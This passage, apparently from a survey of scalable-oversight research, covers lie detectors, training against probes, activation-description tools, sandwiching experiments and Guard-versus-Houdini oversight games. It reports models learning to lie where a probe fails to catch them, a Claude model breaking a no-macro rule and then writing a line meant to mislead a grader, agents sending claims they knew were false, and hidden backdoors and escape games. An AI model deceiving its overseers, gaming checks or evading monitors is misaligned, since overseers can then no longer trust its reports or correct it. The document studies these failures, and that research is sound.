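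Most such tests use models that researchers have told to lie. Cooney and colleagues also wanted models that had learned to lie in training. This is hard, because a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. The researchers found limited evidence of such hidden beliefs in seven existing sets of models, so they trained their own and checked that each belief showed up in the model's other behavior. For example, one model believed that the user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating her words into French, but denied knowing her gender when asked.

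The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it lets through. Guessing gives 50%.

| What the detector reads | Lies on instruction | Lies learned in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations during the answer | 85% | 52% |
| Activations when the model replies to "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Yes-or-no replies to 50 unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |

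An AI judge that read the models' written reasoning reached 82% on the learned lies, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. For lies on instruction, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, but nobody knows whether this holds for learned lies. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors may be useful as one auditing tool among several but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

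### Training against a lie detector

Developers will be tempted to use a good lie detector in training, where it could teach the model either to be honest or to evade the detector. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tests which happens. Its 65,000 examples each pair a question about supplied facts with a true and a false reply. In one, a finance chief asks an app's AI assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the assistant's records show that the app recommended unsuitable content to children.

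The researchers trained a probe on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1, to imitate raters who prefer a pleasing lie unless something alerts them. If the probe catches a share *d* of lies, a model that lies without regard to the probe earns on average

2(1 − *d*) − *d* = 2 − 3*d*,

which beats telling the truth only if *d* is below one third. But models that practiced on their own replies learned which lies the probe missed. They ended up lying more than 85% of the time when the probe caught fewer than about 75% of the original lies. When it caught over 90%, they became honest.

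The detection rate depends on how many false alarms the developer accepts. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the probe detected about 68% of lies, and at 1% it detected about 91%. Each alarm sends an answer to an expensive reviewer, so a developer who tried to save money by allowing fewer alarms could end up with a model that nearly always lies.

Keeping the model close to an honest starting version reduced the lying. Training it on fixed pairs of replies instead of its own attempts also helped, keeping deception under 25% at realistic detection rates. The experiments used small Llama models, with at most eight billion parameters, and every lie directly contradicted the supplied facts. Cundy and Gleave expect that larger models may need fewer examples to find lies that a detector misses, although detectors also improve with model size.

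One recommendation is to keep a second detector out of training to see whether the model has adapted to the first. *Fixed or just hidden?* suggests looking for a gap between how many episodes each detector flags. In its simulations, when only concealed cheating remained, the second detector would be expected to flag about six times as many episodes as the one used in training.

### Describing activations in words

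Unlike a probe, which gives only a score, newer tools produce sentences, so they can reveal problems nobody thought to look for. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduced one kind, a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. Developers train it on questions whose answers they know, such as what a hidden system prompt contained.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers. One model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. After a warm start on summaries written by Claude, training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure by

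variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activation).

Their versions for three Claude models scored 0.6 to 0.8. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that this score compares lists of numbers, so it doesn't show that the description is true. The descriptions do contain made-up details. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text didn't mention. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur over several neighboring words are more reliable than those that don't.

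The tool has still produced evidence about intent. Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". It wrote nothing about a grader, but the descriptions of its activations referred to misleading one. In another case, a rigged calculator gave Opus 4.6 the answer 492, and the model reported its own correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception only when it wrote the number, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

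They also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test. They took descriptions at 50 points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned a test. This method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. But in the blackmail evaluation, the tool found suspicion less often than the model expressed it in writing.

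Each transcript has 50 chances to be flagged by mistake, so small error rates add up. If each description had a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly mentioning a test, independently of the others, about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) would be falsely flagged. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the results to compare evaluations, not to estimate how often the model believes it is in a test.

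Other researchers have tested the tool on models trained to hint at a secret word but never write it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that the tool's descriptions included the word at 14% to 27% of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) recovered most of the words by describing how the trained model's activations differed from the original model's. A common objection is that the tool may reconstruct the surrounding text and guess the word from that, as it could guess "moon" from hints about tides and craters.

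Activation oracles have similar weaknesses. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists invented details and vagueness among the oracles' main problems, and its improved training made them easier to use but only slightly more capable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording of a question could shift an oracle's scores by 10% either way. A leading question also gives an oracle a hint to guess from, a problem that unprompted descriptions avoid. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. A supervisor can't rely on an oracle's stated confidence either, because *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that it doesn't reflect uncertainty in the activations.

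No one seems to have published a test of training a model against either tool. Natural language autoencoders generate about 500 tokens for each activation, so running them on everything a model writes during training would take too much compute. Developers could still train against the tools indirectly, for example by changing the training data until graders no longer appear in the descriptions. But they wouldn't know whether the model had stopped representing graders or now represented them in a way the tool missed.

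### A sincere report can be wrong

All these methods try to reveal what the model believes. If the treasurer's agent mistakenly believes the wrong invoice is to blame, it has nothing to confess, and even a perfect lie detector would not flag its answer.

This limits how much honesty can help on hard requests. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are wrong, and the model never reports a flaw in a right one. The table shows how far a supervisor could trust the answers in which the model reports no flaw.

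| Errors the model notices | Noticed errors it reports | Answers without a reported flaw that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 90% | 44% |
| 50% | 100% | 46% |
| 90% | 100% | 81% |

Making the model perfectly honest adds only two percentage points here, while making it better at noticing its own errors adds 35.

Beliefs can also change while a model works. *Trilemma* (2026) put agents in situations where honesty conflicted with confidentiality and finishing the task. Twenty agents acknowledged in their reasoning that a claim was false but sent it anyway. According to the paper, 18 of them first argued the doubt away, and 12 of those ended up treating the claim as true. If questioned afterwards, those 12 might have sincerely reported something false. Activations from when they still had doubts could be more informative.

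An honest report also depends on how the model understood the request. The first part of OpenAI's confession helps because it lists the requirements the model thought its answer had to meet. If the treasurer reads "make the totals match", she can tell without checking the accounts that the agent misunderstood her. She is less likely to notice a missing requirement, such as a rule against altering last year's records that she took for granted and never mentioned.

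## Testing a supervision method where the answer is known

A supervisor who has chosen critics, debate or confessions can find out whether the method works by trying it on answers that somebody else can check. As when testing an unaided evaluator, she mainly needs to know how many wrong answers get through. She also has to show that the method beats two simpler options: letting people judge alone, and accepting every answer the model gives.

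### How to run the test

1. Choose tasks that experts can judge and the test supervisors can't. The model should know more than the supervisors but still make plenty of mistakes.
2. Keep the experts away until the end, along with anything they have written about the tasks.
3. Give the supervisors the method, and have them record a verdict and a confidence level for each answer.
4. Compare their accuracy with that of similar people without the method, the model alone and the experts.
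5. Work out the false approval rate separately.
6. Repeat with harder tasks, and with a model that is trying to mislead the supervisors.

Ajeya Cotra proposed the core of this design in 2021. She called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between the supervisors' and the experts'. Her example was GPT-3, an early language model trained on far more medical research than any one doctor has read, along with a lot of bad advice. She asked whether people with no medical training could get it to give only good advice without consulting a doctor or a medical book. Doctors would judge the results afterwards.

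Step 2 is easy to get wrong because any help from an expert, even writing the instructions, gives the supervisors an advantage that nobody will have on a request beyond human judgment. Researchers can look at the experts' verdicts, change the method and start again, but they are trying to find a method that works the first time, since in real use no expert will tell them that it failed.

The supervisors and the experts should also differ in knowledge but not in values. One reader of Cotra's proposal imagined supervisors who mostly oppose abortion and experts who mostly support it. A method that made the supervisors' verdicts match the experts' would not have made those verdicts more accurate.

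### The first sandwiching experiment

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in 2022. The supervisors only chatted with the model instead of training it, and answer keys replaced the experts. One task used exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers many specialist subjects. The other used questions about 5,000-word stories, with a five-minute limit so that nobody could read a whole story. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the model's help and then another 100 without it.

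| | Exam questions | Story questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, at its best | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Majority vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model beat the model alone by about ten percentage points on both tasks. They beat people alone by 18 points on the exam questions and 28 on the stories. As with PGR, we can calculate how much of the gap between the model alone and the experts the method closed. It closed (75.4 − 65.6)/(90.0 − 65.6), or 40%, on the exam questions and 37% on the stories.

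The participants worked out some sensible tactics. They asked for facts and definitions before asking the question itself, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them early. Some presented each option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the conversation each time, to see whether the model's answers contradicted each other. For questions about the stories, they asked for a quotation and then searched the text for it.

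Bowman and colleagues did not think their results justified using the method on more capable models. They revealed the right answer after every question, which real supervisors would never have. They used multiple-choice questions, a format that was probably in the model's training data, and they could elicit only what the model would output when prompted. They also excluded one participant from each task who had scored far above the others without help (84% and 89%). Sandwiching requires people who lack the relevant ability, but excluding the best performers makes it harder to see when the model's help is useless.

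They also worried about confident mistakes. With the model's help, people's average confidence on exam questions rose from 54% to 80%, slightly above their accuracy. When the weighted majority vote had the maximum confidence the scale allowed (99%), it was right only 81% of the time.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data and found that people were less likely to be right when they went beyond a single exchange with the model. They may have talked longer about harder questions, but the pattern also fits a less encouraging explanation for the exam results, which is that people answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer without checking it.

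This strategy could produce the whole improvement. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest will score about 57%, like the people in the experiment. If she accepts the model's answer instead of guessing, and the model is right 65.6% of the time on those questions, she will score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.656 ≈ 80%.

That is more than people achieved, though the model would probably do worse on the questions she doesn't know, which would lower the figure. The strategy stops helping once the model knows everything that people know.

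### Larger studies with stronger models

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They chose questions so that the model's initial answer was right exactly 75% of the time, and they told participants that it was usually right but not always. In the first experiment, 192 people chatted with a model. In the second, 106 freelancers read a model's answer to each of 48 questions and researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half also got a list of model-written questions to look into. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so both groups would have done slightly better by accepting all of the model's answers. Researching the answers made participants more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

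Jain and colleagues had a better result in fact-checking. People saw only an AI's search results and quotations, and combining their judgments with the AI's own verdicts did better than the AI alone. Rishub Jain has since tested a wider range of tasks with two other teams. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people help on the questions where a model was least confident. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 people judge nearly 4,000 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous or whether a model was lying. The table shows accuracy in the first of Recchia's experiments, in Xu's and in two versions of Shi's.

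| Help that people received | People alone | Model alone | People with help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A conversation with the model | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Its two likeliest answers, with reasons | 28.4% | 37.7% | 38.3% |
| Its three likeliest answers, with reasons | 62.5% | 65.3% | 61.7% |
| Smaller questions, many with suggested answers | 62.5% | 63.4% | 64.5% |

In the last row, help seems to have made people slightly more accurate and put them ahead of the model. But they became much worse at catching its mistakes. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would get 366 wrong. Without help, a majority vote of three people would be right on about 132 of those, and with help on only about 80. People gained overall because they agreed with the model more often when it was right. This wasn't a randomized comparison, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the change. Similarly,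 Xu and colleagues' participants improved significantly only where the model was already right.

These losses matter because people's judgments could have improved the results. In Shi and colleagues' study, someone who always knew whether to trust the people or the model would have been right 78% of the time. None of the methods they tested for choosing between the two came close to that on average.

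Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments suggests that this pattern is common. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people working with AI beat people alone by about half a standard deviation when people were better at the task than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by about the same amount when the AI was better. Expertise doesn't always help. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of 95 people judging tutors' responses to students, experienced tutors often overrode the AI when it was right.

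As models improve, it is getting harder for a supervision method to beat the model's overall accuracy, but a less accurate method can still be worth using. If a model is right 75% of the time, a supervisor who accepts every answer also accepts every mistake. A method with 73% accuracy that caught half of the wrong answers could be much more useful.

Multiple-choice questions also leave out much of what users ask for. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses sandwiching on a more open-ended task, in which people without enough software expertise must get a model to write the requirements document for a program they want. It measures success by how close they come to what an expert supervisor could get from the same model.

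### Models that hide their mistakes

People in these experiments often caught honest mistakes because the model was inconsistent. Recchia and colleagues looked at 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the model was initially wrong. In 20 of them, the model switched to the right answer. In 40 others, people got it to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from different replies, or both. A model that was trying to mislead them could keep its answers consistent.

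To test for this, researchers can tell a model to defend wrong answers, as they do in debate experiments, but they have to choose how often. If the model is wrong half the time, supervisors have good reason to distrust it, and the test won't show how far they would trust a model with a good record. Recchia and colleagues kept their model at 75% accuracy for this reason. It makes sense to run both kinds of test, because tests with a mostly accurate model measure misplaced trust, while tests with a model that is wrong half the time measure resistance to deception.

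Bowkis and colleagues propose a more demanding version with planted errors. A red team prompts an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a blue team looks for them with the help of other agents. The researchers then record which kinds of error each review method misses and how serious those errors are.

Such a test can still be too easy. A model that is told to deceive may refuse or do it badly, which would make the method look better than it is. Researchers should check that the planted errors regularly fool people who don't have the method.

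### Answers that arrive later

Researchers can also use questions whose answers nobody knew when the model was trained. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research projects that finished after the model's training data ends. Testers could give an agent the early notes, code and meeting records, ask it to continue the project, and have non-experts supervise it. The real project's results then serve as ground truth. More finished projects are available for testing older models, because their training data ends earlier, but those models are less capable.

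A test built from finished projects is closer to real research than an exam is, because somebody once had to make the same judgments without knowing the outcome. But scientists abandon many bad ideas without publishing them, so a test built from published successes would rarely show whether a supervisor can recognize a bad idea.

Forecasts are useful for these tests because nobody can know the answers during the test. Supervisors can use a method to decide which of an AI's forecasts to accept, then wait to see which come true. They need outcomes that don't all depend on the same thing. If 50 forecasts are about the effects of one election, a single surprise could make most of them wrong, so researchers would learn much less from them than from 50 unrelated forecasts. Bowkis and colleagues still want tests to include such linked events, because AIs and people will have to combine related evidence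 when they judge whether a new model is safe.

### Rating overseers like chess players

A method that works today may fail when the model is much more capable than its supervisor. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how this depends on the difference in ability. They treat supervision as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to get something past it. Each model gets a separate rating for each role, on the Elo scale that chess players use:

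P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)),

where *G* is the Guard's rating and *H* is the Houdini's. With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins one game in eleven.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena score. They expected a rating to stay flat while a model is too weak to play, rise in a straight line as it improves, and level off once it has mastered the game, as in tic-tac-toe, where any two competent players will draw. From the fitted lines, they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini were 400 points ahead in general ability.

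| Game | What the Houdini does | Oversight succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Hides its identity from five other players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argues for an assigned answer before a judge | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

Debate does best, but its 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by flipping a coin. More encouragingly, models with higher general ability were better judges but no better at winning debates. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the Houdini much more than the Guard. Stronger models produced working backdoors more often, although those backdoors were no harder to spot.

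### When a chain of overseers helps

Instead of overseeing a much stronger model directly, a trusted model could oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every one of them has to succeed. In the simplest case, both roles gain one rating point for each point of general ability. Let *D* be the total gap in general ability and *L* the Guard's lead over a Houdini of the same general ability. With *n* equal steps,

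P(every step succeeds) = [1 / (1 + 10^((*D*/*n* − *L*)/400))]^*n*.

In one of the paper's examples, *D* is 500 and *L* is 200. With a single step, the Houdini is 300 points ahead and oversight succeeds 15% of the time. With two steps of 250 points, each Houdini is only 50 points ahead. Each Guard wins 43% of the time, so both win 18% of the time (0.43²). The table gives results for this example and for a smaller and a larger lead.

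| Steps | *L* = 0 | *L* = 200 | *L* = 600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 15% | 64% |
| 2 | 4% | 18% | 78% |
| 3 | 2% | 16% | 79% |
| 4 | 1% | 14% | 78% |

A chain helps only if the Guard has an advantage over an equally capable Houdini. Each added step is another chance to fail, and after a few steps this outweighs the benefit of smaller gaps. In the paper's example, even the best chain fails four times in five. So a developer who wants each model to supervise the next should first look for a supervision method that strongly favors the overseer.

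The four games are much simpler than real supervision. The formula also treats the steps as independent, but a model that deceives its overseer might then help the next model deceive that overseer too. The models in the study spanned only 274 points on Chatbot Arena, so the estimates for a 400-point gap assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the data.

### From answers people can judge to answers nobody can

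Every test described so far needs an answer that somebody can eventually judge, but people most need these methods when nobody can judge the answer. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that this is true almost by definition, since scalable oversight is for tasks that people struggle to evaluate. Bowkis and colleagues add that researchers can reliably test their solutions only on models weaker than people, and that these models' misbehavior is often easy to catch.

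Defenders of sandwiching can reply that the gap in ability between supervisor and model matters more than the absolute level of either. A layperson supervising a model on surgery is in roughly the position that surgeons will be in with a better model. This is a good reason to run the tests, but the layperson's position differs because surgeons have already worked out the concepts the layperson lacks and explained them in textbooks in the model's training data. A capable model may also be able to distinguish the questions people can check, and behave well only on those.

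Another reply is that researchers don't always need one person who knows the answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates an AI's accuracy from experts who can each say only that a particular answer is wrong. A heart specialist, for example, might be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has. Suppose each question has *K* options and the experts rule out one of the wrong ones at random. Then

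accuracy = 1 − (*K* − 1) × (share of questions on which the AI chose the option that the experts ruled out).

With five options and a share of 10%, the AI is right 60% of the time. This allows testing on questions that no single expert can judge, but only within the experts' combined knowledge.

Failing a sandwiching test is also more informative than passing one. Suppose a supervisor thinks a method has a 50% chance of working on requests that nobody can judge. Suppose also that a method that works on those requests has a 95% chance of passing the test, and a method that doesn't has a 60% chance. A pass should then raise her estimate only to 61%, but a failure should lower it to 11%.

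Testing a method at several levels of difficulty can help predict how it will do on harder requests. Suppose a method approves 10%, 14%, 18% and 22% of the answers in four increasingly hard sets of 100 wrong answers. Extending a straight line through these points gives a rate of 26% at the next level, with a 95% interval of about 17% to 35%. Three levels after that, the line gives 38%, with an interval of about 19% to 57%. So even if the trend is perfectly straight, we can learn little from these results about requests far harder than those in the test.

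The trend may also bend where people can no longer follow what AIs are doing, as Irving expects, and four points on a line can't rule that out. It is unclear where on the scale to put a request that nobody can judge. A steady trend is reasonable evidence about requests slightly harder than those in the test, especially if the model and the kind of task stay the same. Before relying on the trend, a supervisor can fit the line to all but the hardest level and check how well it predicts the result at that level. This would reveal a bend within the tested range, but not one just beyond it.

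## Deciding whether to act on an answer nobody can check

A supervisor may have tested her methods carefully and still face an answer that neither she nor any expert can judge. She has to act on it, refuse it, or find a way to limit the damage if it is wrong. It helps to ask four questions in this order:

1. How bad would a mistake be, and could she undo it?
2. Would the outcome reveal the mistake, and would it do so in time?
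3. How independent are the checks that support the answer?
4. What would she lose by refusing?

She can often decide from the first two questions alone. If a mistake would do little harm and be easy to notice, she can try the answer. If it would be disastrous, permanent and hidden, she should refuse to act on the answer unless the evidence is extraordinarily strong. Most difficult decisions fall between these two cases.

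### Weighing a mistake against a refusal

In rough terms, acting is worthwhile if

P(right) × (gain from acting instead of refusing) > P(wrong) × (expected harm),

where

expected harm = (chance of catching the mistake in time) × (cost of undoing it) + (chance of missing it) × (full harm).

Suppose new AI-written inventory software would save the shop owner $5,000, but a serious bug that she missed would cost her $50,000. If she has no way to catch such a bug, she should install the software only if she is more than 91% sure that it works. Now suppose she first runs it alongside the old software for three months. If the trial reveals nine in ten serious bugs while they cost only $1,000 to fix, the expected loss from a serious bug falls to $5,900, and she needs to be only 54% sure, even though nobody understands the code any better.

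Refusing to act on an answer can be expensive too. If keeping the old software would cost her $20,000 because its maker is about to stop supporting it, the gain from switching rises to $25,000. She would then need to be only 67% sure of the answer to justify switching without a trial.

The formula is less useful when the possible harm is extreme. If a mistake would do 10,000 times as much harm as the answer would do good, she has to be more than 99.99% sure. The chance that she has misjudged the evidence is almost certainly higher than 1 in 10,000, so she can't get that sure by calculating from the evidence.

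The responses below are rules of thumb.

| Request | If the answer is wrong | Suitable response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which of two advertisements will sell more | A small loss that soon shows up in sales | Try it and keep a record |
| New inventory software | A serious loss, but the old system still works | Run both until after a stocktake |
| Whether two drugs are safe together | Possibly a death, but a pharmacist can check | Ask the pharmacist first |
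| Whether to move all her savings into one fund | A large loss that may take years to appear | Risk only what she can afford to lose |
| An unusual treatment for a patient with no other options | Serious harm, but refusing may be as bad | Consider it with the doctors, and agree when to stop |
| Whether a more capable AI is safe to release | Possibly permanent harm, discovered too late | Don't release it on the strength of this answer |

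A trial helps only with mistakes that have noticeable effects while it runs. A shop will notice within days if its new software loses one order in ten, but a flaw that lets strangers read customers' addresses may never affect the shop's accounts. Some decisions also can't be tested on a small scale. The owners of a particle accelerator can test one magnet, but they can't build a tenth of the machine to see whether the physics works.

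### Why ten checks may count as one

Suppose a safe AI model always passes each of ten checks, while an unsafe one passes each check half the time. A single pass then doubles the odds that the model is safe. If the checks are independent, passing all ten multiplies the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If they all share one flaw, an unsafe model that passes the first check will also pass the other nine, so ten passes only double the odds, just as one pass would.

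Even a slight suspicion of a shared flaw makes a big difference. If there is a chance *c* that the ten checks stand or fall together, and they are otherwise independent, passing all of them multiplies the odds by

1 / (*c*/2 + (1 − *c*)/1,024).

This factor is about 168 when *c* is 1% and about 20 when *c* is 10%. More checks of the same kind hardly help, because the factor cannot exceed 2/*c*. A supervisor with a 10% suspicion who ordered another hundred checks would still have odds of about 20 to 1.

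Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten research papers that each provide evidence that a new AI isn't scheming. If all ten assume the same theory of how AI models behave, and the theory is wrong, they can all mislead at once. AI-written papers are especially likely to share assumptions in this way, because the AIs that wrote them may share weights and training data. Human reviewers also share biases.

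Comparing the papers two at a time won't find every link. For example, if three switches are wired so that an even number of them is always on, you can't predict either of the others from one switch, but you can work out the third from any two. Links can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once.

A supervisor usually gains more from one check of a different kind than from several more of the same kind. If three copies of one model have approved a program, she could run hidden tests on it or ask a programmer who hasn't seen the copies' verdicts. She can also list the assumptions each check depends on and see which ones several checks share.

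Using fewer pieces of evidence makes the links easier to trace, but if an AI chooses which pieces to keep, the user has to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI run a few new studies that capture what a large body of research found. A second AI would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and the new studies would be scored on how well it did. People could then check a handful of studies instead of thousands. However, the new studies could score well by reproducing a flaw shared by all the original research.

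### Becoming more cautious after mistakes

An AI agent may make thousands of decisions, and its supervisor may care more about how often they do harm than about any one of them. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, propose a way to control that rate:

1. The agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. One option is always a safe fallback, such as doing nothing.
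2. A group of overseers, which can be weaker AI models, also score each action. The action's penalty is the sum of the differences between the scores they give it and the scores they give the fallback.
3. The system chooses the action with the highest value of usefulness − λ × penalty, where λ sets how cautious it is.
4. Once the supervisor knows whether the action did harm, λ changes by η × (harm − target rate). Harm is 1 or 0 in the simplest case, and η sets the size of the adjustments.

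With a target rate of 5% and a step size η of 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. So 19 harmless actions cancel one harmful one, which keeps the long-run rate of harm to about one in 20. If λ rises far enough, the system always chooses the fallback. Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm eventually falls to or below the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces.

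The method was tested on 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a quick, a medium and a thorough fix for each problem, and about half the time it was told to hide a security flaw in the thorough one. The overseers were ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, and each saw the proposed fix and four random files from the project. The quick fix was the fallback.

| Policy | Fixes chosen that hid a flaw | Problems solved |
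| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the thorough fix | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Always the quick fix | 0% | 12.0% |

The method kept close to its targets, but with a target of 5%, it gained only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points by which the thorough fixes beat the quick ones. Even with poor overseers, the system would hit the target by using the fallback more often, so hitting it doesn't mean that the overseers could recognize the hidden flaws.

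The more serious limitation is in step 4. In the experiment, the system learned after every choice whether the fix contained a planted flaw. When nobody can check an answer, harm may go unnoticed, and the system would then count the action as harmless. Each time this happened, λ would fall by another 0.015, so the system would become less cautious while it was doing harm.

The method still works when verdicts arrive late. If they arrive up to 100 actions late, the guaranteed limit on average harm over 1,000 actions rises by ten percentage points, and this increase shrinks as the number of actions grows. The method therefore suits decisions such as stock orders, whose results come in after a few weeks. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes and that a safe fallback can be hard to define. A low average rate of harm does not rule out a single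 fatal mistake, and a patient who will die without treatment has no safe fallback.

### Testing whether people still understand the work

A company can also check whether its own staff understand what AI is producing for them. Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield propose a formal test of this in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. It resembles a thesis defense:

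1. Independent auditors with technical expertise and inside access choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change in how the company trains its models, and study it.
2. They call a meeting with the people responsible, at notice too short for them to learn what they should already have known.
3. Those people explain the work for up to about 90 minutes. They may use AI to find and display things, but not to answer questions.
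4. For each important aspect of the work, at least one of them has to give adequate answers. Nobody has to explain a model's inner workings better than the field as a whole can.
5. If they fail, the company pauses every release that depends on the work until they can explain it. Repeated failures suspend the team's authority to release anything.

Random audits would soon expose a widespread problem. If nobody understands a quarter of the company's projects, 17 audits have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If the share is 5%, the same chance takes 90 audits. But auditing 17 of 1,000 projects at random would miss any particular dangerous project 98% of the time, so auditors also have to look for warning signs.

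One possible sign is how much people comment on each other's code. Bodkin and colleagues studied more than 2,000 public code repositories. By mid-2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early-2024 rate for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. The typical regular contributor was also submitting nearly three times as much code, so reviewers may be writing about as many comments as before but spreading them over far more code. Private companies may differ, though OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

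No company has tried these audits, and the grading standards still need work. Auditors who depend on a company for income or access may be reluctant to fail its teams, and a company under competitive pressure may weaken the rules. Bodkin and colleagues would address this with outside oversight and, ideally, legal requirements that apply to all competitors.

Even with better auditors, people could understand an argument thoroughly, pass an audit on it, and still be wrong to believe it, as physicists in 1880 could have done with the aether. An argument that no human can follow would always fail, however sound it was, so requiring an audit in those cases means always refusing to act. Refusing may be right for changes to powerful AI systems, where an error could spread into every later model, but it is harder to defend where mistakes are easy to reverse.

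### When AIs do the safety research

The hardest case is research on alignment itself, once AIs do most of it. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which people and current AIs study the next model and estimate the probability that it is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the company deploys the model, which then helps to assess its successor. The AIs could sabotage this research, or everyone could fail to find a way to align the next model, in which case people would at least know that they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with a third possibility, that the assessment is convincing but wrong even though nobody sabotaged it.

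Researchers cannot safely give a very capable model the chance to do serious harm, so they have to judge how it would behave from honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. Human judgment is unreliable on fuzzy tasks like this, so training an AI to give answers that reviewers approve of will favor the errors they miss. Researchers then have to combine thousands of linked results into one probability. Eventually AIs will also design the measures of progress, and a flaw in one measure will affect all the research that uses it.

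Researchers in other sciences make such errors too, but later experiments tend to expose them. In alignment research, the release of a dangerous model could be what exposes the error. Bowkis and colleagues make a good case that this could happen, but they don't estimate how likely it is.

Leike is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that people don't have to align a superintelligence themselves, only build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. Since alignment research is their own field, they will be able to understand the AI's work. They can also score much of it, using PGR for weak-to-strong generalization, automated audits for the behavior of finished models, and automated red teaming for methods of containing misbehaving AIs.

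Leike counts automated alignment research as a hard fuzzy task, the kind on which his team made little progress in 2025. He thinks researchers can work around this by letting AIs try many ideas, picking out the interesting results and having AIs replicate them many times. He also says his team spends very little time on decisions based on research taste. But a decision about which result to trust may determine what a team does for a year, even if it takes only an hour to make.

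Replication also doesn't correct mistakes that copies of one model share. A commenter on Leike's essay argued that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes, and that research by a few closely related models would lose this advantage. The commenter also pointed out that researchers make fuzzy judgments throughout the work, including what to plot and which patterns to mention, so reviewers can't separate these judgments out for special attention. Even when people can read the work, they may not. Leike reports that Claude already did most of his team's reading of transcripts.

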